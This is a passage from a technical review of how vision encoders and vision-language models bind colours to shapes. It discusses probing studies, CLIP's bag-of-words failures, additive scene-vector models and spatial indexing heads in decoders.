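With SigLIP, every input gave at least 99.6% accuracy when the target was alone, so the summary vector can represent a single object's colour and shape. On ordinary cluttered images, the summary vector gave 62% accuracy with 10 to 19 other objects and 42% with 40 or more, compared with 17% for guessing. These scores are far above the 3.2% on pairs, as expected if the classifier relies on feature counts. Such a classifier often guesses correctly on a single image, but an exchange leaves the counts unchanged, so it gives the same answer for both images in a pair and gets at least one wrong. Consistent with this, adding more objects of the target's shape raised the accuracy of the plain average by up to 28 points, and adding more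 of the alternative target shape lowered it by up to 25.

Michalkiewicz and colleagues attribute the failure to dilution. If an edit changes *M* of *N* tokens, the plain average moves by only *M*/*N* times their mean change. With 9 of 729 tokens, that is 1.2%, which variation in the irrelevant objects can easily hide. However, cancellation may explain part of the failure. In the exchange, the target goes from red to purple while another object goes from purple to red, so the two changes partly cancel in the average. They would cancel completely if each token were just a sum of separate colour and shape vectors. In a second task, with only black shapes, the edit changed the target's shape without a compensating change elsewhere. The plain average then gave 58.9% on SigLIP, where guessing gives 25%, even though the target was half as large.

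Natural photographs were much harder. Michalkiewicz and colleagues asked for the colours of two objects of the same category in one photograph, such as the animal above and the animal below. Both answers were correct for 3.8% of pairs using the summary vector, compared with 2.3% using the question alone. A weighted average whose query came from the question raised this to 17.0%. Using the true location raised it only to 33.0%, partly because the colour labels are noisy and many objects have several colours. It is unclear what the 33.0% measures. The main text describes averaging the patch tokens inside the object's box, but the appendix describes cropping the object and enlarging it to fill the image, which would remove the rest of the scene before encoding.

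### Larger vocabularies, occlusion and photographs

Huang and colleagues also measured binding in harder conditions, but there they used a different representation, the [CLS] vector joined to the plain average of the patch tokens. These results therefore concern summary vectors, and do not show how much binding a probe could recover from the patch tokens if it could select among them.

Huang and colleagues varied the vocabulary from 1 to 7 colours and 1 to 7 shapes, and tested CLIP on all 49 pairs of vocabulary sizes. The share of information recovered beyond features fell as the vocabulary grew, but far more slowly than the number of possible scenes increased. With 7 colours and 7 shapes, it was 47.7% of about 43 bits. The maximum number of objects also grew, because they set it to half the number of colour-shape combinations. With the largest vocabulary, the maximum was 24, and most images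 had 20 or more objects because every permitted set of objects was equally likely. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more colours and shapes from that of more crowded images.

The occlusion test used CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple three-dimensional objects. Objects hide one another when the camera is low and separate as it rises. From the lowest of five camera heights to the highest, the share that DINOv2-Large retained beyond features was 45.0%, 51.1%, 53.3%, 55.4% and 58.7%. Camera height also changes the angle and apparent size of the objects, so occlusion may not be the only cause. In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, object size explained the apparent effect of occlusion on patch grouping.

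The paper also describes these scenes inconsistently. One part lists 4 colours and 3 shapes, which makes 12 possible objects and at most 12 bits of uncertainty, but the reported bits and percentages imply about 12.9 bits. Another part describes 96 possible objects, which also vary in material and size. The inconsistency does not affect the upward trend, but it makes the percentages hard to compare with those from other datasets.

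Visual Genome is a collection of photographs in which people labelled objects and their attributes. Huang and colleagues paired its 20 most frequent object classes either with 20 colours or with the 20 most frequent attributes of any kind. The table shows the share of information beyond features on each dataset. The ColorShape results are for 7 colours and 7 shapes.

| model | ColorShape | CLEVR | photographs, colours | photographs, attributes |
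|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 41.8% | 61.0% | 41.8% | 47.0% |
| CLIP, 224 pixels | 47.7% | 68.1% | 45.8% | 39.9% |
| CLIP, 336 pixels | 56.4% | 68.5% | 46.4% | 45.6% |

The values for photographs are similar to those for ColorShape, but their calculation is less reliable. In the generated datasets, the rules for making the images determine the entropy exactly. For photographs, Huang and colleagues had to estimate it by assuming that objects occur independently. Real objects such as cars and roads often appear together, so some of the apparent binding may be learned associations between them.

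Raising CLIP's input from 224 to 336 pixels increased the number of 14-pixel patches from 256 to 576. Gains ranged from 0.4 points on CLEVR to 8.7 on ColorShape. Huang and colleagues suggest that finer patches help the model bind features. When patches are smaller relative to the objects, fewer tokens cover parts of two objects, which would matter most in the crowded ColorShape images.

### Limits of near-perfect binding

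Huang and colleagues describe binding in the patch tokens as almost perfect, but their evidence comes from one dataset in which the objects never overlap. A token in such scenes usually covers one object and perhaps some background, so location can account for nearly all of the binding. Tokens would be less likely to cover only one object if objects overlapped.

A patch in the middle of a large red square contains no outline, so the network has to copy information between patches or represent that they belong together, using something like the same-object signal of Li and colleagues. Since that signal weakens with distance, a result for 18 small objects may not hold for a few large ones.

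The probes were also trained on all 64 objects, so the test images contained new sets of colours and shapes but no new colour-shape combinations. A stricter test would leave all red squares out of the training images and then check whether combining the shared matrices for red and for square detects them. Success would show that the code extends to new combinations, as a code built from separate features should.

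A high score is also a poor measure of how much the network itself contributed. Processing cannot add information about the scene, so the pixels already contain all the binding information found in later layers. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes the same point about language models, whose internal representations contain no more information about grammar than the original sentence. But processing can make information easier to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines information by what a limited family of models can extract, and by this definition a layer can increase it. The 94.1% is best understood as a measure of how much binding information one kind of attention probe can use. Running the same probe on an untrained network, or directly on the pixels of each patch, would show how much of that comes from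 DINOv2's training. Huang and colleagues report neither comparison.

A network may not use information that a probe can extract. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from vision transformers trained to count objects. Probes could recover the count accurately from the object tokens in the last layer, but replacing those tokens did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, replacing object tokens did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap in language models, where many features that contributed to a probe's output had little influence on the model's behaviour.

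Lepori and colleagues' exchanges provide the missing causal evidence for colour and shape, but only in models fine-tuned to compare two objects that fitted neatly into patches. Researchers could use the same method to test DINOv2 on scenes with 18 objects. They would exchange the colour parts of two objects' tokens in an early layer, leave the shape parts alone, and check whether the [CLS] vector changes as it does when the objects' colours are exchanged in the image.

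## How one vector represents a scene with several objects

CLIP's image encoder turns an image into one vector *u*, and its text encoder turns a caption into one vector *v* with the same number of dimensions. Their cosine similarity, *u*·*v* / (|*u*| |*v*|), measures how well the image and caption match. Neither encoder receives the other's input, so a caption about a red square can't direct the image encoder to the red square's patches. Any information about which colour goes with which shape has to be in *u* already.

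CLIP learns from batches of images with their captions. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between image *i* and caption *j*, the loss for image *i* is

−log [exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/τ)],

where τ is a learned constant, and a second term does the same for each caption. The loss is low when every image is closer to its own caption than to the others in the batch. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2023), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, argued that a model can achieve this without binding. A batch with a photograph of a brown dog on a green sofa hardly ever includes a caption about a green dog on a brown sofa, so a list of the things and colours in the photograph is enough to find the right caption.

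### Captions with exchanged features

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested CLIP by rearranging the words of an image's caption and checking whether CLIP rated the original as a better match for the image than the rearranged version. They concluded that CLIP treats images and captions as bags of words, meaning collections without order or structure.

Lewis, Nayak and colleagues reported a similar weakness with computer-generated scenes of two objects in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2024). For a scene with a yellow sphere and a red cube, the candidate captions might be "yellow sphere", "yellow cube", "red sphere", "blue cube" and "purple cylinder", of which only the first is correct. Kang, Song and colleagues ran this test on two versions of CLIP in *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) and reported accuracies of 22.2% and 20.2%. They put the accuracy of guessing at 25%.

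Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) argue in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* that captions of single objects make the test unfair. "Yellow cube" is wrong but uses a feature of each object, while the correct "yellow sphere" leaves out the red cube. With the five captions above, a model that detected all four features but not their pairing would rate three captions equally and be right a third of the time. CLIP's lower scores suggest that it favours captions that draw on both objects, which fits their argument.

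*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) reported an early sign of the problem in unCLIP, a system that generates images from CLIP's image vectors. When unCLIP reconstructed images, it often gave one object's attributes to another. The paper suggested that this happened because CLIP's vector does not explicitly bind attributes to objects. But the vector might have contained information about which attributes belonged to which object in a form that the generator did not learn to use.

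### Binding within images and within captions

Koishigarina and colleagues separated these possibilities by testing each encoder on its own. For each kind of object, such as the cube, they trained a linear probe to predict its colour from only the image vector or only the caption vector. They used CLEVR scenes with two differently shaped objects, and PUG:SPARE, a set of rendered scenes they made with two coloured animals each. They also tested whether CLIP matched the image to its full caption or to the same caption with the colours swapped.

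| test | CLEVR | PUG:SPARE |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP chooses between two captions | 58% | 50% |
| linear probe on the image vector | 96% | 95% |
| linear probe on the caption vector | 100% | 100% |
| choice between captions after their repair | 95% | 94% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time for the captions and 12.5% of the time for the eight colours. But 12.5% is too low a baseline for binding. A probe with access only to the colours in the scene could pick one of the two and be right 50% of the time on PUG:SPARE and about 56% on CLEVR, where both objects sometimes have the same colour. The probes scored far above these higher baselines.

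As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues reset CLIP's encoders to random weights and trained them to report which colours were present, without linking them to objects. Linear probes on the resulting vectors named an object's colour correctly in 66% of CLEVR images and 85% of captions. These scores were lower than CLIP's, which the researchers take as evidence that bag-of-words vectors lack information about which colour belongs to which object. But a true bag of words should give about 56%, so the control's caption vectors must still have contained a good deal of this information. Training a network to list colours evidently does not force it to discard other information.

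As the number of objects in a scene rose from two to ten, the probes' accuracy fell from about 90% to about 60% for image vectors but stayed above 80% for captions. Part of the fall comes from the scoring, because a scene with three cubes counted as correct only if the probe identified the colours of all three.

Another experiment used the visual search task from psychology. Each image contained green spheres and red cubes, and half the images also contained one red sphere. Linear classifiers on CLIP's image vector detected the red sphere with over 80% accuracy among up to 35 objects, while a randomly initialised CLIP stayed at chance. Feature counts alone are enough to solve this task, although Koishigarina and colleagues argue that a bag of words would barely change when the red sphere appears. A linear classifier can subtract the number of cubes from the number of red objects, which gives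 one if the red sphere is present and zero if it is not. The result is therefore weaker evidence of binding than the two-object probes, where swapping the colours leaves every count the same.

If each vector contains the pairing, the comparison between them must lose it. A small example shows how. Suppose that the first four numbers of each vector record red, blue, square and circle, and that a number *p* is 1 for a red square with a blue circle and −1 for a blue square with a red circle. The image encoder puts *p* fifth and the text encoder puts it sixth:

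image: (1, 1, 1, 1, *p*, 0)  caption: (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, *p*)

A probe can recover *p* from either vector. But the dot product of any image vector with any caption vector is 4, whether or not the pairings agree. Moving the caption's sixth number to fifth place would make the dot product 5 for the right caption and 3 for the wrong one.

Koishigarina and colleagues propose doing this with a learned matrix *A*, which changes the score from *u*·*v* to *u*·*Av*. They froze both encoders and trained only the matrix, using captions with swapped colours as wrong answers. Accuracy at choosing between captions rose to the 95% and 94% in the table. Training without the swapped captions worked almost as well, at 95% and 90%. The cosine similarity between the weights of the image and caption probes also rose on CLEVR, from 0.20 to 0.75.

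A matrix trained on photographs from COCO gave smaller gains on SugarCrepe, a benchmark of photographs with plausible wrong captions. Accuracy rose from 62% to 74% on the part where the wrong captions swap words. The matrix also worsened recognition of single objects, lowering accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs from 56% to 46%.

The repair does not extend to new combinations of features. In the scenes above, the test images contained new pairs of objects, but each object, such as a brown cube, could appear in training alongside a different object. On the data of Lewis and colleagues, where some colour-shape combinations never occur in training, the repaired CLIP scored 1.3%. When Koishigarina and colleagues reshuffled the same data so that every combination occurred in training, it scored 94.3%. The matrix seems to align each combination from training separately, rather than apply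 a general rule for pairing a colour with a shape.

### Scenes as sums of objects

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, looked for the form in which a scene vector contains its objects. ("Concept" is their word for a feature such as red or cube.) They proposed that the vector for a scene with objects *o*₁ and *o*₂ is approximately a sum,

*f*(scene) ≈ *u*(*o*₁) + *u*(*o*₂),

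much as the response of some convolutional layers to a pair of objects is close to the average of the separate responses. They estimated *u*(red cube) by averaging the vectors of all scenes with a red cube. In a second version they also kept apart the scenes in which the red cube was the first or the second object, which allows for position.

They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation between scene vectors that the sum accounts for. R² is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a prediction no better than the average scene vector. The table gives the results for the image encoder on PUG:SPARE, without and with position.

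| | untrained network | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| sum of object vectors, R² | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.75 / 0.84 |
| sum of feature vectors, R² | 0.14 / 0.34 | 0.30 / 0.71 |

The second row replaces each object vector with a sum of separate vectors for its features, such as red plus lion. With position included, these sums explain most of what the object vectors explain. Explaining the remaining 13 points requires vectors for whole objects. For captions, CLIP's sums fitted even better, with an R² of 0.92 using object vectors and 0.84 using feature vectors.

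The fit also has to be close enough to identify a scene. Uselis and colleagues added up the estimated object vectors and looked for the nearest real scene vector. With CLIP, the nearest vector belonged to the right scene 93% of the time, compared with 25% for the untrained network.

To find out what each part of the vector contributes, the researchers subtracted either the scene's feature vectors or its object vectors from it and then trained linear probes on what was left. An answer counted as correct only if the probe scored everything in the scene above everything that was absent.

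| subtracted | features, untrained | objects, untrained | features, CLIP | objects, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 76% | 71% | 94% | 96% |
| feature vectors | 6% | 66% | 5% | 85% |
| object vectors | 4% | 0% | 2% | 1% |

An appendix gives lower object scores for CLIP on the same scenes, 88% before subtracting the feature vectors and 73% after. Subtracting the vectors of randomly reassigned features or objects lowered scores far less than subtracting the actual ones.

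The collapses in the table follow almost automatically from how Uselis and colleagues estimated the object vectors, so they do little to support the conclusion that these vectors are responsible for object recognition. The red-cube vector is the average of all scenes with a red cube. Once it is subtracted, those scenes have nearly the same average as scenes with any other object, and a linear probe needs a difference in averages to tell them apart. The same would happen in almost any network, and did happen in the untrained one.

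The 85% is more informative because it shows that CLIP's image vector has a component that depends on the combination of colour and shape. In the earlier notation, an object's vector is *f*(colour) + *g*(shape) + *h*(colour, shape), where *h* is whatever the separate features do not account for. Subtracting the feature vectors removes *f* and *g*, so the probe must be using *h*.

The untrained network has one too, since its object score fell only from 71% to 66%. A random network mixes its inputs nonlinearly, and with only two objects this leaves traces of the pairing that a probe can learn. Part of the probing success in CLIP therefore does not come from training. Koishigarina and colleagues did not run their colour probes on an untrained network. The "random" row in their results is the chance of guessing a colour correctly.

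### Replacing one object in the vector

If scene vectors are sums, it should be possible to exchange one object by arithmetic. To turn a red cube beside a blue sphere into a green cube beside a blue sphere, Uselis and colleagues computed

*f*(scene) − *u*(red cube) + *u*(green cube)

and checked whether the nearest real scene vector belonged to the intended scene. It usually did when the two original objects had no feature in common. When they shared a colour or a shape, the edit mostly failed.

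| scenes and model | no shared feature | shared feature |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, CLIP base | 100% | 38% |
| CLEVR, CLIP large | 98% | 10% |
| CLEVR, DINOv2 base | 89% | 30% |
| flat shapes, CLIP base | 99% | 14% |

Object vectors taken from images of single objects worked nearly as well in the easy case, where the base CLIP model scored 97% on CLEVR, but it scored only 8% when the objects shared a feature.

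Uselis and colleagues suggest that shared features interfere with one another. This would happen if two red objects added less than twice as much red to the vector as one. Subtracting a whole red cube from a scene with a red cube and a red sphere would then also remove some of the red that represents the sphere. Weaker edits, which subtract and add only a fraction of the object vectors, often worked better in such scenes, which is consistent with this explanation. A sum of object vectors therefore describes a scene well mainly when the objects share no features.

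They also tried the edit on 625 generated pictures of everyday objects with patterned surfaces, such as a striped mug next to a floral vase, and found the right scene 68% of the time. All these edits change the vector after the encoder has finished, so they show how the vectors are arranged but not whether CLIP uses that arrangement. CLIP mostly doesn't use it when comparing images with captions.

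### New combinations of familiar features

Uselis and colleagues next asked whether a simple rule connects features to object vectors. They trained a small network to predict a scene's vector from a list of each object's features, then tested it on scenes made entirely of objects absent from its training. They checked whether linear probes trained on real scene vectors could identify the features and objects in the predicted vectors.

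The probes recognised features in up to 97% of the predicted CLIP image vectors, but recognised the objects in at most 20%. Results were worse for DINOv2 and only slightly better for CLIP's captions, at 21%. These figures are generous, because Uselis and colleagues kept the best result from many network sizes and training settings. Two methods based on decision trees did no better.

The split between *f*, *g* and *h* explains the gap. A model can learn *f*(red) from other red objects and *g*(cube) from other cubes, but it can predict *h*(red, cube) only if *h* follows a pattern across combinations. In CLIP, *h* seems to follow no pattern that these methods could find, as if the encoder had learned each combination separately. If so, the image and text encoders share no rule that would make their outputs match for a new combination.

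This can explain the 1.3% on unseen combinations, but not all of CLIP's failures, since CLIP also confuses captions about red cubes and blue spheres, which its training data probably included. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' explanation covers those cases better, because a loss that seldom depends on pairing does little to align the two encoders even on common objects. The tests may also have had too few combinations to learn a rule from, which would have limited the predictions. CLEVR has only 24 colour-shape combinations and PUG:SPARE has 96.

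### Models that learn to bind

Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of transformer encoders from scratch to test whether any model of this kind can learn a general rule. In each pair, one encoder processed a scene of up to two objects, and the other processed a single feature or object to look for. As in CLIP, the two encoders' outputs were compared only by cosine similarity. The scenes were lists of symbols instead of images, and the test scenes contained only objects that had never occurred in training. To pass, a model had to score the objects in a scene higher than objects formed by swapping their features.

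With 400 possible objects, the models became accurate only after training on about half of them. With 2,500 or more, training on about 30% was enough. With 125,000 (three features with 50 values each), accuracy went from below chance at 30% to nearly perfect at 40%. As the number of possible objects grew, the models needed to train on a smaller share of them but more in total, from about 200 objects to about 50,000.

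The training was also much better suited to binding than CLIP's. In every batch, the models had to find individual objects, and the wrong answers included ones with swapped features. The result shows that one vector can support binding on unseen combinations, but it is still unclear whether a model could learn this from ordinary captions. Uselis and colleagues repeated the experiment using images of coloured squares with coloured borders, and the models still learned a simple rule when the images were noisy and the squares overlapped.

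### Sums and products

The simplest rule for distinguishing the two scenes at the beginning of this article multiplies features together. It gives red and square the value 1, and blue and circle the value −1.

| | sum of the features | sum of each object's product |
|---|---|---|
| red square, blue circle | (1 + 1) + (−1 − 1) = 0 | (1 × 1) + (−1 × −1) = 2 |
| blue square, red circle | (−1 + 1) + (1 − 1) = 0 | (−1 × 1) + (1 × −1) = −2 |

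The sum is 0 for both scenes, while the products give 2 and −2. The rule also covers new combinations. A model can learn red's value from red circles and square's value from blue squares, then compute the product for a red square without having encountered one. Unlike a conjunction code, the rule needs only one value for each feature.

Uselis and colleagues fitted three formulas of this kind to the scene vectors of their trained models. In the formulas, *cᵢ* and *sᵢ* are the colour and shape of object *i*, every *u* and *v* is a learned vector, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

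- Additive: Σᵢ [*u*(*cᵢ*) + *u*(*sᵢ*)]
- Product for each object: the additive formula plus Σᵢ *vᵢ*(*cᵢ*) ⊙ *vᵢ*(*sᵢ*)
- Global product: the additive formula plus *v*₁(*c*₁) ⊙ *v*₁(*s*₁) ⊙ *v*₂(*c*₂) ⊙ *v*₂(*s*₂)

All three formulas predicted features well on new objects. The additive formula failed to predict the objects themselves, and the global product did best, especially with many possible objects. Across about 500 models, the better a model generalised, the better the global product fitted it. When Uselis and colleagues fitted the global product to CLIP and DINOv2, object recognition stayed near zero.

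It is odd that the global product did best, because multiplying all four features should lose the pairing. In the example above, the product of all four values is 1 for both scenes. The formula can separate them only because *v*₁ and *v*₂ differ, which gives red in the first object a different vector from red in the second. The additive formula has no such vectors. Some of the products' advantage may therefore come from marking which object a feature belongs to, which is closer to a slot than to a combination of colour with shape. An additive formula with separate vectors for the two objects would test this.

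### Whether one vector is enough

Kang and colleagues argue that no model like CLIP can represent both the contents of a scene and the pairing of its features. They first ask where the vector for an image of two objects should lie if it is to be as close as possible to the vectors of those objects and as far as possible from all others. The answer is the direction of their sum. They then reason that a red car must stay close to cars in general, so its colour can add only a small change, and they assume that red adds the same vector to every object:

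red car = (1 − δ)·car + *p*·red

black ball = (1 − δ)·ball + *q*·black

Here δ is a small number, and *p* and *q* are the strengths of red and black. The two lines add up to (1 − δ)(car + ball) + *p*·red + *q*·black. A black car and a red ball give exactly the same total, so the two scenes can't be told apart from the vector.

The conclusion depends on the assumption about colour, which amounts to setting *h* to zero. Kang and colleagues call this a strong assumption and state that the result still holds if random noise is added to the colour's effect. But if the added term instead has a fixed value for each combination, the two totals will generally differ, and their condition for binding requires only that the vectors differ. Their first step is also stricter than necessary, because recognising the contents of a scene only requires present objects to score higher than absent ones, and many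 vectors near the sum would satisfy that.

The measurements also contradict the assumption. CLIP has a component that depends on the combination, and the models that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch recognised both features and objects by cosine similarity. Kang and colleagues also write that re-projecting CLIP's vectors can't repair them, but the matrix of Koishigarina and colleagues does repair them for familiar combinations. There may still be a practical trade-off, because that matrix made CLIP worse at classifying ImageNet photographs. Kang and colleagues make similar arguments about spatial relations and negation, which Uselis and colleagues did not test.

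In *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025) argue that training data limits how well CLIP binds attributes to objects. They trained small CLIP models on images of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size and other attributes. In one version, they modelled the captions on 100 annotated image-caption pairs from the web, whose captions often describe only the most prominent object and few of its attributes. The models then chose the right colours over swapped ones 50 to 55% of the time (chance is 50%), even with larger batches and longer vectors. With the same architecture, the scores were 88 to 100% when every image had two objects and the captions described both in suitable detail. Adding captions with swapped attributes was not enough by itself.

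### Repairs that keep the patches

Other fixes drop the single image vector. Kang and colleagues compute a grid of similarities between every word token and every patch token, then train a small convolutional network to score the grid. This raised CLIP's accuracy from 20.2% to 39.9% on the two-object test from Lewis and colleagues, and from 63.1% to 95.7% on photographs of coloured fruit and vegetables.

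Assouel, Bordes and colleagues (2025), in *Object-centric Binding in Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining*, represent an image with several vectors, called slots. A language model splits the caption into phrases such as "red apple" and "blue car". Each phrase becomes a query, and the queries compete for the image patches, as in slot attention, to produce one slot per phrase. A few spare queries take up whatever the caption leaves out. The model then scores the match between image and caption by comparing each phrase with its own slot, which keeps it from confusing the apple's colour with the car's.

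On rendered scenes with pairs of textured animals, this model chose the right caption over one with swapped textures 97% of the time, without any swapped captions in training. An ordinary CLIP model fine-tuned on the same scenes reached 70%, and between 78% and 86% when Assouel and colleagues added swapped captions to the training data. Gurung and colleagues object that the language model does most of the binding, since it attaches "red" to "apple" before the comparison starts. The language model does bind the words in the caption, but the full model still has to find the red apple in the image. The drawback is that the slots depend on the caption, so a search engine could no longer store one finished vector per image and compare it with any query.

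### Two objects and eighteen

The linear probes in this section recovered the pairing from a summary vector with over 90% accuracy, whereas those used by Huang and colleagues recovered almost none of it from DINOv2's [CLS] vector. The difference in models is probably not the main reason, because Uselis and colleagues also tested a smaller DINOv2 on two-object CLEVR scenes, and linear probes recognised both objects 92% of the time.

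The two studies differ more in the questions they asked. Koishigarina and colleagues asked for the colour of an object already known to be present, and in practice there were two colours to choose from. Huang and colleagues asked which of 64 feature combinations were present in scenes with 18 objects, and gave credit only for information beyond the list of features.

The number of objects matters because each one adds its own variation to the vector. If each of the other objects shifts the score for "red square" by an independent random amount of typical size σ, 17 of them together shift it by about √17 σ, roughly four times as much as one does. The part of the vector that depends on the combination is small to begin with, so this variation could easily keep a linear probe from detecting it.

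However, random variation can't be the whole explanation, because a quadratic probe recovered much more from the same crowded scenes. If those vectors were exact sums of 64 independent object vectors, a linear probe could identify every object, however many there were. The additive description that fits two objects so well must therefore become inaccurate somewhere between two and 18 objects. In CLEVR, the fit was already worse with three objects, with an R² of 0.72 compared with 0.78 to 0.83 for two.

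## How a language decoder uses location to find an object's features

Vision-language models that pass patch tokens to a language decoder don't have to fit a whole scene into one vector. But to name the colour of a square, the decoder has to find the square's tokens among hundreds of others and read the colour from those alone.

### How patch tokens enter the decoder

LLaVA-1.5 has one of the simplest designs. Its vision encoder, which comes from CLIP, cuts an image of 336 by 336 pixels into 24 × 24 patches (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026, *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*). A two-layer network then converts each of the 576 patch tokens into a vector as long as the decoder's word vectors, and the decoder processes image tokens and words as one sequence. Some models shorten this sequence. Qwen2-VL, for example, merges each block of 2 × 2 patches into one token,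 which covers 28 by 28 pixels.

Inside the decoder, a token can use information only from tokens that come before it. The image comes before the question, so the question can't change the image tokens, as Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) note in *Who Is Left of Whom?* The decoder therefore has to look for the square while processing the words of the question and the last token of the text, from which it predicts the next word.

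The decoder can get location from the patch tokens, where the encoder may have encoded it, and from each token's position in the sequence, which the decoder's attention takes into account. In LLaVA-1.5, for example, a token 24 places later in the sequence is one row lower in the image, so the decoder could infer the layout even if the tokens contained no location information.

### Finding the missing object

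*Visual symbolic mechanisms*, by Rim Assouel, Declan Campbell and colleagues, traces the search in Qwen2-VL-7B, whose decoder has 28 layers. The model receives an image of several coloured shapes and has to complete a caption that lists all but one of them. If the image contains an orange and a purple triangle and the caption mentions the orange one, the right continuation is "purple triangle".

Across images, the last token's activations separated clearly by the missing object's location in layers 19 and 20, and by its colour and shape in layers 23 to 27. This suggests that the decoder first works out where the missing object is, then uses that location as a spatial index to retrieve the object's features.

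To find the attention heads responsible, they used activation patching, an intervention that copies activations from one run of the model into another. They ran the model on a second image with the same caption, copied the output of one head at the last token into the run on the original image, and measured how far this moved the model towards a predicted wrong answer. They used two kinds of second image:

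| | original image | objects swapped | missing object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | orange triangle | purple triangle | orange triangle |
| right | purple triangle | orange triangle | pink triangle |
| location of the missing object | right | left | right |
| colour of the missing object | purple | purple | pink |

Swapping the objects changes the location of the missing object but not its colour. A head that passes on location will therefore output "left" instead of "right". Later layers will then retrieve whatever is on the left of the original image, so the model should answer "orange". A head that passes on colour outputs "purple" in both runs and has no effect. Replacing the missing object changes its colour but not its location, so only a head that passes on features should push the answer towards "pink".

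The location heads were mostly in layers 18 to 21 and the retrieval heads in layers 21 to 27. Retrieval heads attended mainly to the image tokens of the missing object, while location heads attended mainly to the words describing the previous object. Those words apparently already carry that object's location, which the decoder needs to avoid naming the same object twice.

The later version of the paper, published at ICLR 2026, treats this as a separate stage. Assouel, Campbell and colleagues swapped the objects again but patched the heads' outputs at the words "orange triangle" instead of at the last token. These words then carried the location of the purple triangle, and the model tended to repeat "orange". The heads with this effect were in layers 12 to 16. The location heads were now mainly in layers 18 and 19, and the retrieval heads in layers 20 to 27. They also extended the patching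 from one model to seven, from the Qwen and LLaVA families, and found the same order of stages in all of them.

Other groups have found similar sequences. Cui and colleagues patched the last token of Qwen2-VL-7B, replacing its whole representation with one from a run with different colours and a different question. Patching at any layer up to 19 left the answer unchanged. At layers 20 to 22, it changed the answer to the colour at the other run's target position in the original image, and from layer 23 it changed the answer to the colour from the other image. In three further models, Song and colleagues found that location information moves from the image tokens to the words that name the objects, and then to the last token. *Who Says What* (2026) reports a comparable progression in models that process video and sound.

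### Swapping the keys of two objects

If a retrieval head finds an object by its location, its query should contain that location and the keys of the object's tokens should match it. To test this, Assouel, Campbell and colleagues used images with four objects in a 2 × 2 grid, each with its own colour and shape and each covering four tokens. They asked Qwen2-VL-7B for the colour of one of the shapes. They then measured the average difference between the keys at two grid positions A and B,

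*D* = E[*x*_B − *x*_A],

where *x*_A and *x*_B are the mean keys of the objects at A and B in one image, and E is the average over images. They added this difference to the keys at A and subtracted it from those at B:

*K*′_A = *K*_A + *D*  and  *K*′_B = *K*_B − *D*.

To see why this should swap the objects, suppose that each key is the sum of a content part *c* and a location part *p*. If every object appears equally often at A and B, the content parts cancel in the average and *D* = *p*_B − *p*_A. For a square at A and a circle at B, the new keys are

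square: *c*(square) + *p*_B  and  circle: *c*(circle) + *p*_A.

A question about the square still leads to a query for location A, but the circle's tokens now match that query, so the head attends to them and retrieves the circle's colour.

When the researchers made this change in the layers with retrieval heads, the model gave the other object's colour in 93 to 99% of cases, depending on the pair of positions. The change had far less effect in earlier layers. It also had far less effect when they applied it to all layers at once, perhaps because it then also disturbed the earlier step of finding the named shape.

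The result is evidence that the index is independent of content, because one vector averaged over many images redirects the search whatever the two objects look like. If the decoder used a separate code for each combination, such as "square at the top left", a vector averaged over other objects would not transfer so well. These indices resemble the binding IDs of text-only language models, which also work for any content.

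The researchers measured and tested *D* at the same four positions in a regular grid, so the result doesn't show that the index extends to new ones. In a fixed grid, an object's coordinates, its position relative to the other objects and its rank in reading order all change together, so their effects can't be separated. Rank seems to matter, since the model always listed the objects of a 2 × 2 grid in reading order and was less consistent with irregular layouts. Each object also filled its own cell, so the experiment can't distinguish a code for the location from a tag on the object there.

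The ICLR version addresses part of this. It placed a 2 × 2 group of objects in each corner of a 3 × 3 grid in turn, so the central cell always belonged to the group but had a different position within it each time. In the Qwen models, the index followed the position within the group more closely than the position in the image. The difference was smaller in the LLaVA models. This version also repeated the key swap in six models. It applied the swap before the decoder adds its own position codes to the keys, so the effect does not come from changing those codes.

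Assouel, Campbell and colleagues also tested rendered scenes with two coloured animals, replacing the average index for one side with the average index for the other. Every model then named the other animal's colour in more than 79% of cases for every group of heads. This figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the strength of the change and the number of heads that gave the best result. The experiment also goes only modestly beyond the grid, since every scene had one animal clearly on the left and one clearly on the right.

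### Weaker indices when objects share features

When objects share colours and shapes, the spatial index becomes less distinct at both the caption's words and the last token. One comparison used nine objects that either all had different colours and shapes or were the nine combinations of three colours and three shapes.

The first version of the paper left the cause open, while the later one attributes it to interference when the decoder retrieves an object's location. A derivation in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) helps to explain how this could happen. If each patch token is roughly a content vector plus a position vector ψ(*p*), then a word that attends to the image receives the location information

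*M* Σₚ *a*ₚ ψ(*p*),

where *a*ₚ is the attention weight on patch *p* and *M* is a fixed matrix. The word's index is therefore an average over all the places it attends to.

Suppose that the words "red square" give an object 2 points for being red and 2 for being square, and that attention is proportional to the exponential of the score. If nine objects have no features in common, the red square gets e⁴/(e⁴ + 8), or 87% of the attention. If the nine objects are instead all the combinations of three colors and three shapes, two others are red and two others are square, so the red square gets only e⁴/(e⁴ + 4e² + 4), or 62%. The rest of the index comes from the other objects' locations. With 16 objects, the shares are 78% if they have no features in common and 51% if they combine four colors and four shapes.

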